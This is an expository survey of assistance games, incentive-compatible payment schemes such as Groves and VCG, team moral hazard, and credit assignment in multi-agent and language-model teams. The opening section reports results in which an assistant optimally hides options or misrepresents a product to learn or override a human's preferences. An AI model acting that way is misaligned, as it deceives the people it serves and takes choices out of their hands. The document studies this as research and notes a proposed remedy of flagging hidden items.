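For individual actions, the answer depends on the human's behaviour and on the available channels:

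| Situation | Can the best policy for the assistant require interference? |
|---|---|
| The human plays optimally, and the assistant has no private information | no |
| The human plays optimally, and the assistant has private information but no way to send messages | yes |
| The human plays optimally, and the assistant can send free, unlimited messages | no |
| The human picks whatever looks best at once, and the assistant needs to learn their preferences | yes, even if the assistant can send messages |
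| The same, but both can send free, unlimited messages | no |
| The human makes random errors | yes, even if neither has private information |

The first result holds because the human can always ignore the extra detail, which is also why full reporting is optimal when messages are free.

An assistant that wants exactly what the human wants may misreport information as well as withhold it when it has to learn the human's preferences. In another example, a human chooses between two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand of processor. Both available machines have ordinary processors, so if the assistant displays them honestly, the human's choice reveals only their brand preference. If the assistant makes one look like a graphics machine, the choice reveals which type of processor they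 prefer, and the assistant can use this to choose better for them later.

For random errors, Emmons and colleagues use a standard model in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(βu), where u is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the human chooses. Suppose a human has to pick one of two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better, so the human values that one at 4. With β = 1, the averages are as follows:

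- Summary: 0.982 × 4 = 3.93
- Manual: ½ × 0.731 × 1 + ½ × 0.999 × 7 = 3.86

With the manual, the human often makes a mistake when the better setting is worth only 1. The summary prevents most of those mistakes but causes slightly more mistakes when the better setting is worth 7. The overall gain is small here and depends on the model of human error. Emmons and colleagues did not test that model on people.

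In simulations, a human chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two numbers. The human sees one number, and the assistant may see the other. The assistant can hide products, but then the human's information about them goes unused. When the assistant had no private observations, every extra hidden product lowered the average reward. As it observed more, the best number of products to hide rose, up to a point. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, in effect making the choice itself.

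A communication channel removes many of these incentives in theory, but Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to persist in practice because people need time to read messages and can misunderstand them. They suggest that assistants could indicate when they have hidden something and let users reverse it.

In the example with the two computers, the human could reveal the major preference by choosing the first machine to mean "graphics" and the second to mean "ordinary", but only if the assistant knew the code. The general reason, given in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), is that what an assistant can infer from a human's action depends on the human's whole policy, including what the human would have done with a different goal.

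*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) estimates how much an agreed code helps a human and an assistant learn to cooperate over T rounds. The target for its learning methods is about 63% of the reward from the best joint policy. Without prior agreement, the bound on the total shortfall from that target grows roughly as T to the power ¾. If the two sides start with a shared way of encoding instructions as sequences of actions, the bound grows roughly as the square root of T. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the bound is about 1,000 without the shared code and 100 with it.

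*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) considers a case where such an understanding is missing. A warehouse robot proposes to take an item from a high shelf. The move is worth 430 to the team if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The robot's sensors show that the shelf will collapse. The human operator can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound, so she calculates the move's expected value as 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. The robot can ask her to check the plan, which lowers the team's payoff by 100.

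If the operator doesn't take the request as a warning, she relies on her own estimate and lets the robot proceed. Asking would then use up 100 and change nothing, so the robot stays silent and the shelf comes down. When sending messages reduces utility, a team may do best to omit some, but here the silence leaves the team 840 worse off. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator stops the move and the team loses only the 100. The robot is unsure of the operator's priorities and puts the chance that she would want to stop a hazardous move at one half. Even so, Tong calculates that the team would gain an average of 96 from this understanding, compared with never asking.

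If the situation repeats, the operator may learn about the robot's proposals from their results. The robot can also ask even though it expects her to allow the current move, accepting the loss in that round so that she treats its next request as a warning.

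## Getting true reports from agents with separate objectives

Often only the members of a team know their individual utilities, so whoever adds them up has to rely on the members' reports. A member that cares about its own utility can gain by overstating it. Suppose a head office can give one machine to either of two agents with equal weights. The machine is worth 6 to agent 1 and 10 to agent 2, in the same units. The head office asks both for their values and gives the machine to whichever reports more. If both are truthful, agent 2 gets it and the team utility is 10. But agent 1 then gets nothing, so it does better to report 11 and take the machine, which lowers the team utility to 6. Agent 2 has the same reason to report 12, and soon the head office can't learn the true values from the reports.

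Economists' main remedy for false reports is to make an agent's payment, as well as the head's decision, depend on what the agent reports.

### Paying each agent for the others' gains

Groves treats an organisation as a game that its head designs. The employees choose what to observe, report and do, and each wants as much pay as possible. The head chooses the pay rules, which are optimal if the joint policy that is best for the head is also a Nash equilibrium among the employees.

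One familiar rule pays a wage to employees who do the right thing and nothing to the rest. To apply it, the head must know what the right thing was, which depends on information the employees hold. Profit sharing gives each employee a salary plus a fixed share of the organisation's profit, so the head needs to know only the total profit. Each employee's pay is then a rescaled team utility, and nobody gains by a false report as long as the others follow the best policy.

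In a conglomerate, the head may not see the total either. Groves's model has several divisions, whose profits add up to the firm's. Each division's profit depends on the head's decision, its own manager's decision and local circumstances that only its manager observes. One division's circumstances give no information about another's, and the managers communicate only with the head. Each division keeps its own profit, and the head can add a bonus or a charge, using nothing but the reports. Groves's solution is to pay manager i

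(the other divisions' expected profits, given the reports) − Aᵢ

where Aᵢ is a constant. If the other managers follow the best joint policy, manager i's expected total is the firm's expected profit minus Aᵢ, whatever i reports or does. What is best for the firm is then best for i. This step needs the divisions' circumstances to be independent. A lie by manager i gives the head a false picture of i's division, but the head's estimate of the other divisions' profits is still right on average. If the circumstances were correlated, the same lie could distort that estimate too, and i might profit from the distortion.

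In the machine example, with Aᵢ at zero, agent 1's total under each rule is as follows:

| What agent 1 receives | If it reports 6 (true) | If it reports 11 (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own value only | 0 | 6 |
| Half of the actual total | 5 | 3 |
| Its own value plus a Groves payment | 0 + 10 = 10 | 6 + 0 = 6 |

Half-shares and Groves payments both make the lie unprofitable, but they differ when agent 2 misreports. Suppose agent 2 reports 4 by mistake. Under half-shares, agent 1 does best to misreport too, giving a value below 4, so that agent 2 still gets the machine and each agent receives 5 instead of 3. Under Groves payments, agent 1 gets 6 by reporting the truth and 4 by letting agent 2 have the machine, so it still does best to report the truth.

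Maskin (2001), in *Roy Radner and incentive theory*, gives a short proof that this always holds. Let vᵢ(x) be the value of decision x to agent i. With Groves payments, agent i's total is

vᵢ(x) + Σ vⱼ(x) + kᵢ

where the sum runs over the other agents' reported values, and kᵢ can depend on the others' reports but not on i's. The head chooses x to maximise the sum of all the reported values. If i reports truthfully, the head is therefore maximising i's own total, and no other report can lead to a better x. Truth is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the others say. Under profit sharing it is only a Nash equilibrium. Green and Laffont showed that no other form of payment makes truth dominant while still selecting the best decision, and Maskin gives an argument for this under some smoothness conditions.

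The proof assumes that an agent's utility is its value for the decision plus the payment, so every agent must value whatever the head uses as payment. It also assumes private values, meaning that no agent's value depends on what another agent knows. Suppose agent 1 has inspected the machine and found a fault that makes it useless to agent 2, though agent 1 could still sell it for 6 as scrap. If agent 1 reports the fault, it gets the machine and a total of 6. If it reports that the machine is sound, the head gives the machine to agent 2, counts a gain of 10 and pays agent 1 that amount. If each agent instead received half of the actual total, this lie would earn agent 1 nothing, because the total would be zero. According to Maskin, Radner and Williams showed that truth can be dominant with shared information of this kind only if the part of an agent's value that depends on the others' information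 is the same whatever the decision.

### What the payments cost

In the machine example, the head pays 10 to agent 1 to allocate a machine worth 10. With n agents, the payments add up to n − 1 times the team utility. *Optimal Coordination of Loosely-Coupled Self-Interested Robots* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2006) gives the example of prospectors who each send a robot to search the same riverbed for gold. A coordinator using Groves payments would have to pay out on the order of n times the value of all the gold.

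The head can recover money through kᵢ, which the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule sets to what the other agents would have received without agent i. Without agent 1, agent 2 would still get 10, so agent 1's charge of 10 cancels its payment and leaves it with zero. Without agent 2, agent 1 would get 6, so agent 2 pays 6 and keeps 4. If agent 1 instead reports 11, it gets a machine worth 6 but is charged 10, so it loses 4. Each truthful agent ends up with what it adds to the team's result. The same idea is behind the difference rewards that engineers use to train cooperative agents.

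The head now has a surplus of 6 instead of a deficit, but the agents as a group have lost that money. The head can't simply hand it back, because agent 1 would again gain by overstating its value. If the head splits agent 2's payment of 6 equally, agent 1 receives 3. If agent 1 had reported 9.90, agent 2 would have paid 9.90 and agent 1 would have received 4.95.

In 1979, Kenneth Arrow and, separately, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published a way to balance the budget. It replaces the others' reported gains with the gains the head would expect before hearing their reports. Suppose the machine is equally likely to be worth 6 or 12 to agent 1 and, independently, 4 or 10 to agent 2. If agent 1 reports 6, agent 2 gets the machine half the time, when its value is 10, so agent 1 receives 5. If agent 1 reports 12, agent 2 never gets the machine and agent 1 receives nothing. Agent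 2 can fund these payments, since its own report doesn't affect them, and agent 1 can likewise fund agent 2's, so no money enters or leaves the group.

If its true value is 6, agent 1 expects ½ × 6 + 5 = 8 from reporting truthfully and 6 from reporting 12. But truthful reporting is no longer a dominant strategy, because if agent 1 knew that agent 2's value was 10, it would get 5 from the truth and 6 from the lie. With a balanced budget, truthful reporting therefore depends on what the agents believe about each other.

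Agents can also collude. With plain Groves payments, agent 2 gets the machine whether it reports 10 or 100, but the higher report raises agent 1's payment from 10 to 100. Agent 2 loses nothing by lying and could ask agent 1 for a share of the extra 90. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, the agents would collude by understating a value instead. Agent 1 could report zero, which would reduce agent 2's charge from 6 to zero without affecting agent 1.

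### What people did with Groves payments

Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes (2006), in *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting*, tested both kinds of pay on 198 students and employees of a German technical university. Participants acted as division managers in pairs, and a computer acted as headquarters. In every round, each manager learned their own division's productivity, a number from 1.4 to 2.1, and reported a figure to headquarters. The computer divided 120 units of a resource between the two divisions, giving more to the one with the higher report. After 12 practice rounds against a computer, each participant played ten paid rounds with the same anonymous partner.

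Under profit sharing, a manager earned 10% of the two divisions' actual profits. Under Groves payments, a manager earned 10% of the sum of their own division's actual profit and the profit implied by the other division's report. Managers paid no charge. If both productivities were 1.8, two truthful managers earned 8.4 points each under Groves payments, while two who reported 2.1 earned 10.2 each. But a manager whose partner reported 2.1 could earn 10.8 by being truthful, so managers who agreed to overstate faced a prisoner's dilemma.

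In some groups, partners could chat anonymously before reporting but couldn't make binding agreements or side payments. In one group, each participant also faced a 10% chance of an audit in every round and lost that round's points if the audit found a false report.

| Pay rule | Truthful reports | Overstatements | Headquarters' loss per round, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, no chat | 44% | 37% | 3.03 |
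| Groves, chat | 22% | 73% | 4.15 |
| Groves, chat and audits | 64% | 31% | 2.04 |
| Profit sharing, no chat | 49% | 32% | 1.26 |
| Profit sharing, chat | 73% | 19% | 0.63 |

The last column shows how much less headquarters kept, after paying the managers, than if everyone had reported truthfully. It excludes the cost of the audits.

Without chat, participants showed little sign of colluding under Groves payments. Both partners overstated in only 33 of 190 cases, and Arnold and colleagues attribute the false reports mainly to misunderstanding or to concern for the partner. Only 63% of these participants could say afterwards that truthful reporting was best for them individually. With chat, most pairs told each other their true productivities and agreed to overstate them to headquarters. Participants kept these agreements 236 times out of 247, and did so even in the final rounds, when they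 had no future cooperation to protect. Audits made the agreements rarer, but participants still kept 94% of them.

Chat had the opposite effect under profit sharing. The managers had no reason to deceive headquarters about the allocation, but they needed to coordinate their reports, because the allocation stays the same if both overstate by the same amount. The experiment allowed reports slightly outside the true range so that several such equilibria existed. Pairs reached one of these equilibria in 30% of cases without chat and in 75% with it.

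Headquarters lost significantly less under profit sharing with chat than under any of the Groves conditions. Without chat, profit sharing significantly outperformed only Groves payments with chat, so the evidence for profit sharing is strongest where people can talk. The results cover one version of Groves payments, in which people always earn more when their partner overstates.

Groves payments had done better in earlier experiments. Arnold and colleagues cite a 1990 study by Waller and Bishop, in which 48% of reports were truthful under Groves payments and misreporting was more common when managers earned a share of their own division's profit. In 1994, Chow, Hirst and Shields found that Groves payments also produced more truthful reports than a pay scheme by the economist Martin Weitzman. In 2000, Chow, Hwang and Liao found less misreporting under Groves payments than under another theoretical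 scheme, but more than when a third player allocated the resources and audited managers who earned a share of their division's profit. As Arnold and colleagues point out, none of the alternative schemes was designed for divisions that compete for the same resource, so these comparisons were weak tests of Groves payments.

### When the work itself takes effort

The managers in the experiment only had to report a number. Reporting a false number saves no effort, so even a 10% share of the profit favours honesty. Real managers also have to work, and a small share may not motivate them to.

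Suppose two agents produce an output of e₁ + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are their efforts, and an effort of e costs the agent that makes it e²/2. The team utility is

V = e₁ + e₂ − e₁²/2 − e₂²/2

which is highest when both efforts are 1. Output is then 2, the two costs add up to 1, and the surplus is 1. If the agents instead split the output equally, agent 1 maximises

½(e₁ + e₂) − e₁²/2

and chooses an effort of ½. So does agent 2. Output falls to 1, the costs fall to 0.25 in total, and the surplus is 0.75.

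Sharing the output equally is different from sharing a utility. Half of V is half the output minus half of both agents' costs. An agent that received this would choose an effort of 1, because rescaling a utility doesn't change which choice is best. An agent that receives half the output still bears its own cost in full. To turn half the output into half of V, the partners would have to compensate each other for effort, which they can't do if neither can observe how hard the other works.

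Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that changing the shares doesn't solve the problem. If pay depends only on total output, and the agents always divide all of it among themselves, the efficient efforts can't be an equilibrium. Border (2004) explains why in the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams*. Suppose both agents in the example are working efficiently, and one slackens just enough to reduce output by 0.01. That agent saves almost 0.01 in effort, so to deter this, its pay must fall by at least as much. But nobody knows which agent slackened, so both must lose that much. Their combined pay would have to fall by almost 0.02, but there is only 0.01 less to divide. Researchers have since tested Holmström's model on language-model agents.

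This applies to complicated sharing rules too. Iwata's *Team production and constant share* shows that no rule that distributes all the output can achieve a higher joint profit than the best fixed shares. In the example, the best fixed shares are equal, so such a rule can achieve a joint profit of at most 0.75.

One solution is to let the group keep less than its full output. Each agent could receive 0.8 if output reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. An agent that expects its partner to make the full effort then gets 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 by doing the same, and at most zero by doing less. But both agents doing nothing is also an equilibrium, since reaching 2 alone would cost an agent 2. Alternatively, an outside owner could pay each agent the whole output minus 1. Each agent would then keep everything its extra effort produced, and would choose an effort of 1. The payments would total 2, equal to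 the output. Holmström saw this as a reason for firms to have owners who don't take part in the work.

However, the owner in the second scheme gains when the team does worse, which makes the owner a malicious agent by the definition used for the rescue robots. If output is x, the owner pays out 2x − 2 and keeps 2 − x. An agent that reduces its effort from 1 to 0.9 loses only 0.005, while the owner gains 0.1, so the owner could profit by bribing the agent to work less.

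Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that schemes that let output leave the group don't generally lead to efficient effort if the agents are risk-averse. But risk aversion can make efficient effort possible under a balanced scheme, which divides all output among the agents. A "massacre" contract, which punishes every agent but one when output is low, achieves efficient effort in more cases than any other balanced contract.

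A better solution is to learn something about who did the work. In one of Maskin's examples, two partners can each work, at a personal cost of 3, or shirk. Output is either 12 or 0. The chance of 12 is two thirds if both work, one third if one does and zero if neither does. To make working worthwhile, each partner must be paid 9 more when output is 12 than when it is 0. These increases total 18, but only 12 is available. The problem can be solved if output can also be 8, provided it is never 8 when partner 1 shirks and never 12 when partner 2 shirks. Giving partner 1 all of the 8 and partner 2 all of the 12 then makes both work and pays out all the output, because each of these outputs is evidence that the partner who receives it worked.

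Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer (2014), in *How to share it out*, use a ranking of the members' efforts, which can contain errors. In the example with e₁ and e₂, suppose each extra unit of effort raises an agent's chance of ranking first by 50 percentage points. The agents split the output equally, and then the lower-ranked agent pays ½ to the higher-ranked one, so no money leaves the team. An extra unit of effort now brings an agent ½ from the output and another ½ on average from the contest, so both choose an effort of 1.

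Gershkov and colleagues also let the team's leader have private information about how productive the team's work will be. With fixed shares, the leader could exaggerate the prospects so that the others worked hard while the leader did little. They prove that a sharing rule based on the leader's report, the output and the ranking can secure a true report and efficient effort while still distributing exactly what the team produced. Their result covers a wide set of cases but requires a ranking that everyone accepts as a basis for pay.

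### Reports that arrive over time

Agents in a sequential problem, such as the prospecting robots, learn new things at every step, and a lie at one step can change which decisions are possible later. Cavallo and colleagues have each robot report its current state at every step. The coordinator chooses the best joint action for the reported states and pays each robot an amount equal to the rewards that the others report.

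In the two-robot example, the best plan gives robot 1 a reward of 4 at each step and robot 2 a reward of 1. Under another plan, each gets 2. Robot 2 can bring about the second plan by falsely reporting a state in which the first isn't possible. Without payments, the lie raises its reward from 1 to 2. With Groves payments, robot 2 also receives an amount equal to robot 1's reward, so it gets 1 + 4 = 5 if it tells the truth and 2 + 2 = 4 if it lies.

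A charge is harder to design for a series of decisions than for a single one. A robot's earlier reports affect what the others can do later, so a charge based on the others' current situation would partly depend on those reports. Cavallo and colleagues instead fix each robot's charge at the start, using the known models of all the robots. The payments and charges then cancel on average, but they may not cancel in a single run, and an unlucky robot may do better by leaving.

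Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, recalculate the charge every period so that each truthful agent's net gain from then on equals what it adds to the team's result, including its own value. Suppose the head only has to make agent 1 wait one period while agent 2 uses the machine, instead of refusing agent 1 altogether, and that a period's delay reduces any value by 10%. Agent 1 then loses only 0.6 from agent 2's turn, so agent 2 pays 0.6 instead of 6. Under this scheme, telling the truth is best whatever the others' current information, no agent ever does better by leaving, and the head never runs a deficit. However, an agent may still regret a report when new information arrives later, and the agents still lose money as a group, though less in this example.

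Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, also balance the budget. They start with a "team mechanism", which pays each agent the sum of the others' utilities in every period. Under this mechanism, agents with private values want to report truthfully and, if some actions are hidden, to act as instructed. But the payments have to come from outside. Using expected gains, as in the 1979 method, runs into the same problem as when agent 1 knew agent 2's value. Agents learn about each other from past reports, and so learn when lying would benefit them.

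Athey and Segal therefore pay an agent only for the change that its newest report makes to the others' expected future utilities. If the agent is truthful, these changes average zero whatever the others have done, so the others can fund the payments without gaining a reason to distort their own reports. The method needs each agent's information to evolve independently of the others' private information. It also no longer guarantees that truth is an agent's best choice regardless of what the others know, and keeping everyone willing to stay requires further conditions, including patient agents. Bergemann and Välimäki's method avoids these conditions for staying but leaves the head with the surplus.

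### What is possible without payments

If the agents have no currency, the head in the machine example can't learn anything useful from their reports. An agent wants the machine whether it is worth 6 or 10 to that agent, so in either case it would make whichever report gave it the better chance of getting the machine. The head can toss a coin, which gives an average team utility of 8, or use whatever it already knows about the agents.

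When the head chooses among several plans, agents have more to reveal and more ways to misreport. Suppose the head rescales two agents' utilities to run from 0 to 1, as relative utilitarianism does. Agent 1 gives the three plans 1, 0.6 and 0, and agent 2 gives them 0, 0.7 and 1. With weights of 0.55 for agent 1 and 0.45 for agent 2, the second plan, a compromise, wins with about 0.65, against 0.55 for agent 1's favourite and 0.45 for agent 2's. If agent 1 claims that the compromise is worth only 0.2 to it, the compromise drops to about 0.43 and agent 1's favourite wins. Rescaling stops agents from exaggerating all their utilities at once, but it doesn't stop them from understating the value of a compromise.

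Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that when a rule can select any of three or more outcomes, and agents may rank those outcomes in any order, truth is a dominant strategy for every agent only if the rule is a dictatorship. A dictatorship always selects one particular agent's favourite, so the other agents can't gain by lying, but their utilities don't count towards the decision either. Maskin notes that this theorem is why the positive results for payments don't readily extend to settings without them.

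The theorem doesn't rule out rules that get truthful reports when the possible preferences are limited. Suppose three robots at kilometres 1, 2 and 6 along a road have to agree on a meeting point, and each wants it as close as possible to its own position. If the head takes the average of the reported positions, truthful reports put the meeting at kilometre 3, but the third robot can move it to its own position by reporting kilometre 15. If the head takes the middle report instead, the robots meet at kilometre 2. The third robot can't pull the meeting point towards itself, because any report above 2 leaves the middle report unchanged, and the other two can't gain by misreporting for the same reason. When each robot's loss is the distance it has to travel, the middle position also maximises the equally weighted team utility, with a total distance of 5 kilometres against 6 for the average.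 When the loss is the square of the distance, the average is best for the team, so choosing the middle report gives up some team utility to get honest reports.

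## Working out which agent earned the shared reward

The planner of a Dec-POMDP has the joint reward function, so it can calculate how changing one agent's rule would affect the team's reward. Agents that learn by trial and error without this function receive only a single reward for the whole team, and have to infer whether their own actions raised or lowered it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it arises even when every agent has the same objective as the team.

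### How teammates drown out an agent's own effect

Suppose the joint reward is a sum of independent contributions:

G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Each agent has one action that contributes 1 and another that contributes 0, and at the start of training they all choose at random. If an agent tries each action in m runs and compares the average joint rewards, it should find a difference of 1. But its teammates' choices add noise, and the comparison has a standard error of

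√((n − 1) / 2m)

An agent in a team of n needs 2(n − 1) runs of each action for the true difference to be twice the standard error. That is 2 runs of each action in a team of two, 20 in a team of eleven and 200 in a team of 101. The agent's effect on the reward is the same in all three teams, but it accounts for only 1/n of the variation the agent sees.

With too few runs, an agent can learn to do nothing. Suppose robot B delivers a part in 90% of runs on its own. With robot A's help the figure is 95%, and A never spoils a delivery that B would have made. If A helps in 20 runs and waits in 20 others, waiting will look better about one time in six. A may then help less often and so collect less evidence that helping works. It still receives a reward for most runs, because B usually delivers the part without help.

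Researchers call A a lazy agent, but it isn't shirking in the economic sense. A partner who shirks saves effort and leaves the others worse off, whereas A saves nothing and would earn more by helping. A has the right objective but misestimates the value of helping, so there is no conflict of interest to remove. Multiplying A's reward by ten wouldn't help, because the noise would also grow tenfold.

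### The difference reward

A designer can remove much of this noise by giving each agent a difference reward:

Dᵢ = G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(cᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

In this formula, aᵢ is agent i's action, a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions, and cᵢ is a default action, such as doing nothing. If the default contributes zero to the sum above, Dᵢ is xᵢ. In the delivery example, A's difference reward for helping is 1 in the runs that succeed only because A helped and 0 in the rest. Waiting always earns 0, so its difference reward is never higher than the one for helping.

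Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, call an agent's signal "factored" if any action that improves it also improves the team's result. The difference reward meets this condition. Suppose agent i switches from aᵢ to bᵢ while the others keep their actions. The default term doesn't contain i's action, so it cancels:

Dᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − Dᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = G(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − G(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

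The agent's signal rises exactly when the joint reward does, and by the same amount, so the two signals have the same Nash equilibria, including the poor ones.

Suppose three rovers each visit one of three rocks, worth 10, 6 and 2. The team earns a visited rock's value only once, however many rovers visit it. Rover 1 is at the rock worth 10, and rover 3 is at the rock worth 6.

| Rover 2 visits the rock worth | Joint reward | Rover 2's share if visitors split each rock equally | Rover 2's difference reward |
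|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | **5** | 16 − 16 = 0 |
| 6 | 16 | 3 | 16 − 16 = 0 |
| 2 | **18** | 2 | 18 − 16 = **2** |

An equal split would keep rover 2 at the best rock, where it adds nothing. The difference reward leads it to the rock that no other rover has visited. It also keeps the other rovers' experiments from affecting rover 2's reward. If rover 2 stays at the best rock while rover 3 tries the one worth 2, the joint reward drops from 16 to 12, but rover 2's difference reward stays at zero.

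Tumer and Agogino tested a larger version in simulation, with rovers collecting tokens on a grid. With 40 rovers and the most valuable tokens in one corner, rovers that learned from the tokens they collected themselves did worse than rovers moving at random, because they all crowded into that corner. Those that learned from the joint reward did slightly better but improved slowly. Difference rewards worked much better, and came close to the best possible result when the default was an average of the rover's possible moves instead of its absence. As the team grew from 10 to 100 rovers, with the grid and time scaled to match, learning from the joint reward became much less effective, while learning from difference rewards was hardly affected.

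The difference reward resembles a Groves payment with the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves charge, under which a truthful agent receives what it adds to the team's result. With the difference reward, however, the designer calculates the team utility G directly, so agents don't have to report their values.

When agents duplicate each other's work, all their difference rewards can be zero. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents that give the same perfect answer, worth 14 to the team. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so each gets a difference reward of zero. These zeros are a correct guide to what one agent should change, but a designer who removed all three agents because of them would lose the 14.

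The Shapley value avoids the zeros. It averages what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could join the team, which gives each of the three agents 14/3, or about 4.67. But it is not always factored. In the rover example it is the same as the equal split, so it would also keep rover 2 at the wrong rock.

### Credit for messages

Messages need more care because they affect the reward through what other agents do. Suppose one rescue robot has found one person in the east room and another has found three in the west. If the second robot truthfully reports "three", both go west and free three people. If it falsely reports "one", both go east and free one. If the difference reward is calculated by deleting the message but keeping both robots' journeys the same, the number freed doesn't change, so the truth and the lie both earn zero.

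The solution is to hold the other agents' rules fixed instead of their actions, and work out what they would have done without the message. If the robots heard nothing, they would go to the east door, as agreed in advance, and free one person. Telling the truth now earns 3 − 1 = 2 and lying earns 1 − 1 = 0. The proof still holds if we replace G with V, the value of the joint policy, and the agents' actions with their rules. However, this method requires somebody to know or simulate how the listeners would have reacted.

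### From value decomposition to COSAC

Often nobody has a formula for G that can score actions the team never took, so several methods learn an estimate of G. Value decomposition networks (VDN), from 2018, represent the team's value as a sum of one value per agent. QMIX, from the same year, allows any way of combining the agents' values in which the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. In both, if each agent chooses the action with its own highest value, the resulting joint action has the highest estimated team value.

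Neither a sum of individual values nor QMIX can represent every team's reward. Suppose two robots each choose the east or west door, and they earn 1 if they choose the same door and 0 otherwise. A sum would have to total 2 across the two matching outcomes and 0 across the two mismatched ones, but both totals add the same four numbers, which are each robot's values for the two doors. QMIX also fails, because the better door for one robot depends on which door the other chooses.

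COMA, also from 2018, learns a "critic", a model that predicts the team's value for each joint action as a whole. To judge one agent's action, it compares the predicted value with the average across that agent's alternatives, keeping the other agents' actions fixed. With ten agents and four actions each, the critic must predict values for over a million joint actions.

Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, dispense with the critic for teams that act in a fixed order, where each agent sees what the earlier ones did. An agent's credit is

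E[R | actions up to and including its own] − E[R | actions before its own]

where R is the joint reward. COSAC estimates it as follows:

1. The team completes a batch of runs and receives one reward for each.
2. A regression fits the rewards as a sum of values, one for each agent's action.
3. For each agent in turn, the method samples what the later agents might do after the action it took, and after the alternatives. It scores these continuations with the fitted values, so it needs no further rewards.
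4. The agent's policy moves towards actions with positive credit, and the method goes on to the next agent.

The earlier agents' values appear in both expectations and cancel, leaving a direct effect and an indirect effect through the later agents. Suppose a planner picks plan P or Q equally often, and the regression assigns P a value of 1 and Q a value of 0. A coder then writes a good program, worth 4, 75% of the time after P and 25% of the time after Q. The planner's credit for P is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 directly, plus 0.75 × 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 indirectly.

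In small simulated games, Deshmukh and colleagues measured regret, the reward that a team misses while it learns. Plain shared credit had slightly lower regret than COSAC with two agents (0.116 against 0.125), but COSAC had lower regret with ten (0.102 against 0.125). *The Trace Is the State* (2026) proposes C3, which reruns the team from each decision to see what the alternatives would have earned. C3 doesn't rely on a fitted model, but its reruns use up reward evaluations, so on an equal budget it could make fewer updates. Its regret with ten agents was 0.273.

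The results with language models are less clear. Four small models answered ten science questions in turn. When the reward depended on a correct consensus, their final reward averaged 0.910 with COSAC and 0.838 with shared credit. When it depended on individual correctness, shared credit scored slightly higher, but within the margin of error. On ten programming tasks, a team with a planner, an implementer, a reviewer and a finaliser had 61% less regret with COSAC, but one task accounted for 81% of the gain in average reward. Without that task, the reduction in regret was 24%. Both methods reached the same final reward in 22 of 30 runs, so COSAC's advantage on these tasks was mostly in reaching it sooner.

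### Inactive members in teams of language models

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes lazy agents in ReMA, a system in which one language model agent plans the solution to a mathematics problem and another carries out the steps. Both run on the same model weights and learn from whether the final answer is correct. After training, the second agent often wrote nothing or copied the planner.

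Zhang and colleagues measured influence by blocking the model's access to one step and recording how much its next output changed. The second agent's influence rose slightly at first, then fell almost to zero. The pair's score on a mathematics test fell from 75.0 before training to 74.4 after it. An instruction to avoid trivial replies raised the score only to 75.6.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each dialogue's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn dialogue and a four-turn dialogue both succeed, each turn in the shorter one gets twice the weight. Dialogues with a lazy agent tend to be shorter, so training reinforces them more strongly when they succeed. The same division should also discourage short failed dialogues more strongly, although the researchers say the opposite. Their explanation is therefore most convincing for problems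 that the pair usually solves.

Their remedy drops the division, adds a reward for steps that influence what follows, and lets the second agent discard its earlier work and start again. With a seven-billion-parameter model, it averaged 58.4 over seven mathematics tests, compared with 52.0 for ReMA and 55.1 for a single agent trained alone. Removing either of the first two changes lowered the scores on all four tests used to check the parts separately, so the division was not the whole cause.

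*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a difference reward for a similar pair, a Thinker and a Solver. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the score when the Solver works alone, so it gets nothing if the Solver would have succeeded anyway. Compared with a shared reward, this raised accuracy on the main test by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models in one set of experiments. Results on other tests varied widely. On one set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 20% to 35% for one model and fell from 57.5% to 45% for another. Scoring the Solver's solo answers also took extra computation.

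Agents can also be too active. In *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026), small language models searched shared documents for contradictory statements. The joint reward was the team's F1 score, which combines precision (the percentage of reported contradictions that were real) with recall (the percentage of real contradictions that the team found).

| Training signal | F1, four agents | Precision, four agents | F1, eight agents | Precision, eight agents |
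|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 10.5 | 33.3 | 19.5 | 33.9 |
| Each agent's own success | 7.7 | 12.2 | 10.2 | 9.4 |
| Joint reward | 10.9 | 15.3 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| Shapley credit | 15.9 | 58.4 | 20.1 | 49.7 |

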